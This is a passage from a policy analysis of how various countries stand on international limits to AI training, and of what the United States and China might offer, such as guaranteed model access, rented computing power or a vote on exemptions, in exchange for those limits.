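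Dependence on suppliers better explains the Gulf states' positions. Both need American licences for their largest data centres, so neither has much reason to back a plan that Washington opposes. They also have a commercial reason to dislike limits, because a cap on training could reduce demand for the computing power they are paying to build. If Washington came to support limits, they would probably follow. Russia has no legal supply of advanced American chips to lose, and it hopes to buy Chinese ones.

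Dependence doesn't explain why Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO, since both rely on American chips. Ideology doesn't separate the countries well either, because Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are also democracies. The Hindustan Times editorial nonetheless presents the choice as one between democratic principles and Chinese control.

India's security rivalry with China better explains its absence. The two countries have fought along their disputed border and compete to lead the developing world. The Indian Express article on great powers recommends keeping Chinese models out of Indian government systems and warns against depending too much on American ones.

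These positions concern forums, chips and principles. The governments have not yet had to vote on a cap, and some might decide differently if the United States and China jointly proposed one.

### What could the leaders offer in return?

The leaders could offer access to models, chips or a share in decisions. Countries whose companies use American models would value a guarantee against another cut-off like the one in June 2026. The United States would give up little by offering this guarantee, unless it wanted to cut off access again.

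Many followers want chips more than anything else, but supplying them works against the purpose of a limit, because every shipment shortens the time the recipient would need to break out. The nuclear bargain had the same weakness. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The leaders could reduce the danger by renting out computing power in monitored data centres instead of selling chips.

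A say in decisions might matter most to India. Vaishnaw expects India to help write the rules as one of the world's "top three or top four AI ecosystems". Letting India and a few others vote on exemptions from a limit would answer part of its old complaint about nuclear rules, though more voters could make exemptions easier to get.

None of the main public offers so far gives countries access to AI technology in exchange for limits on their own AI development. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, and Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Xi has offered developing countries open models and 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars over five years, but has not asked for such limits in return.

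Brazil or Indonesia can already download Chinese models about six months behind the frontier without promising anything, so they have little reason to support limits in exchange for access. Promised access would be worth much more to them if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, or if the American lead grew to the one or two years that Anthropic wants.
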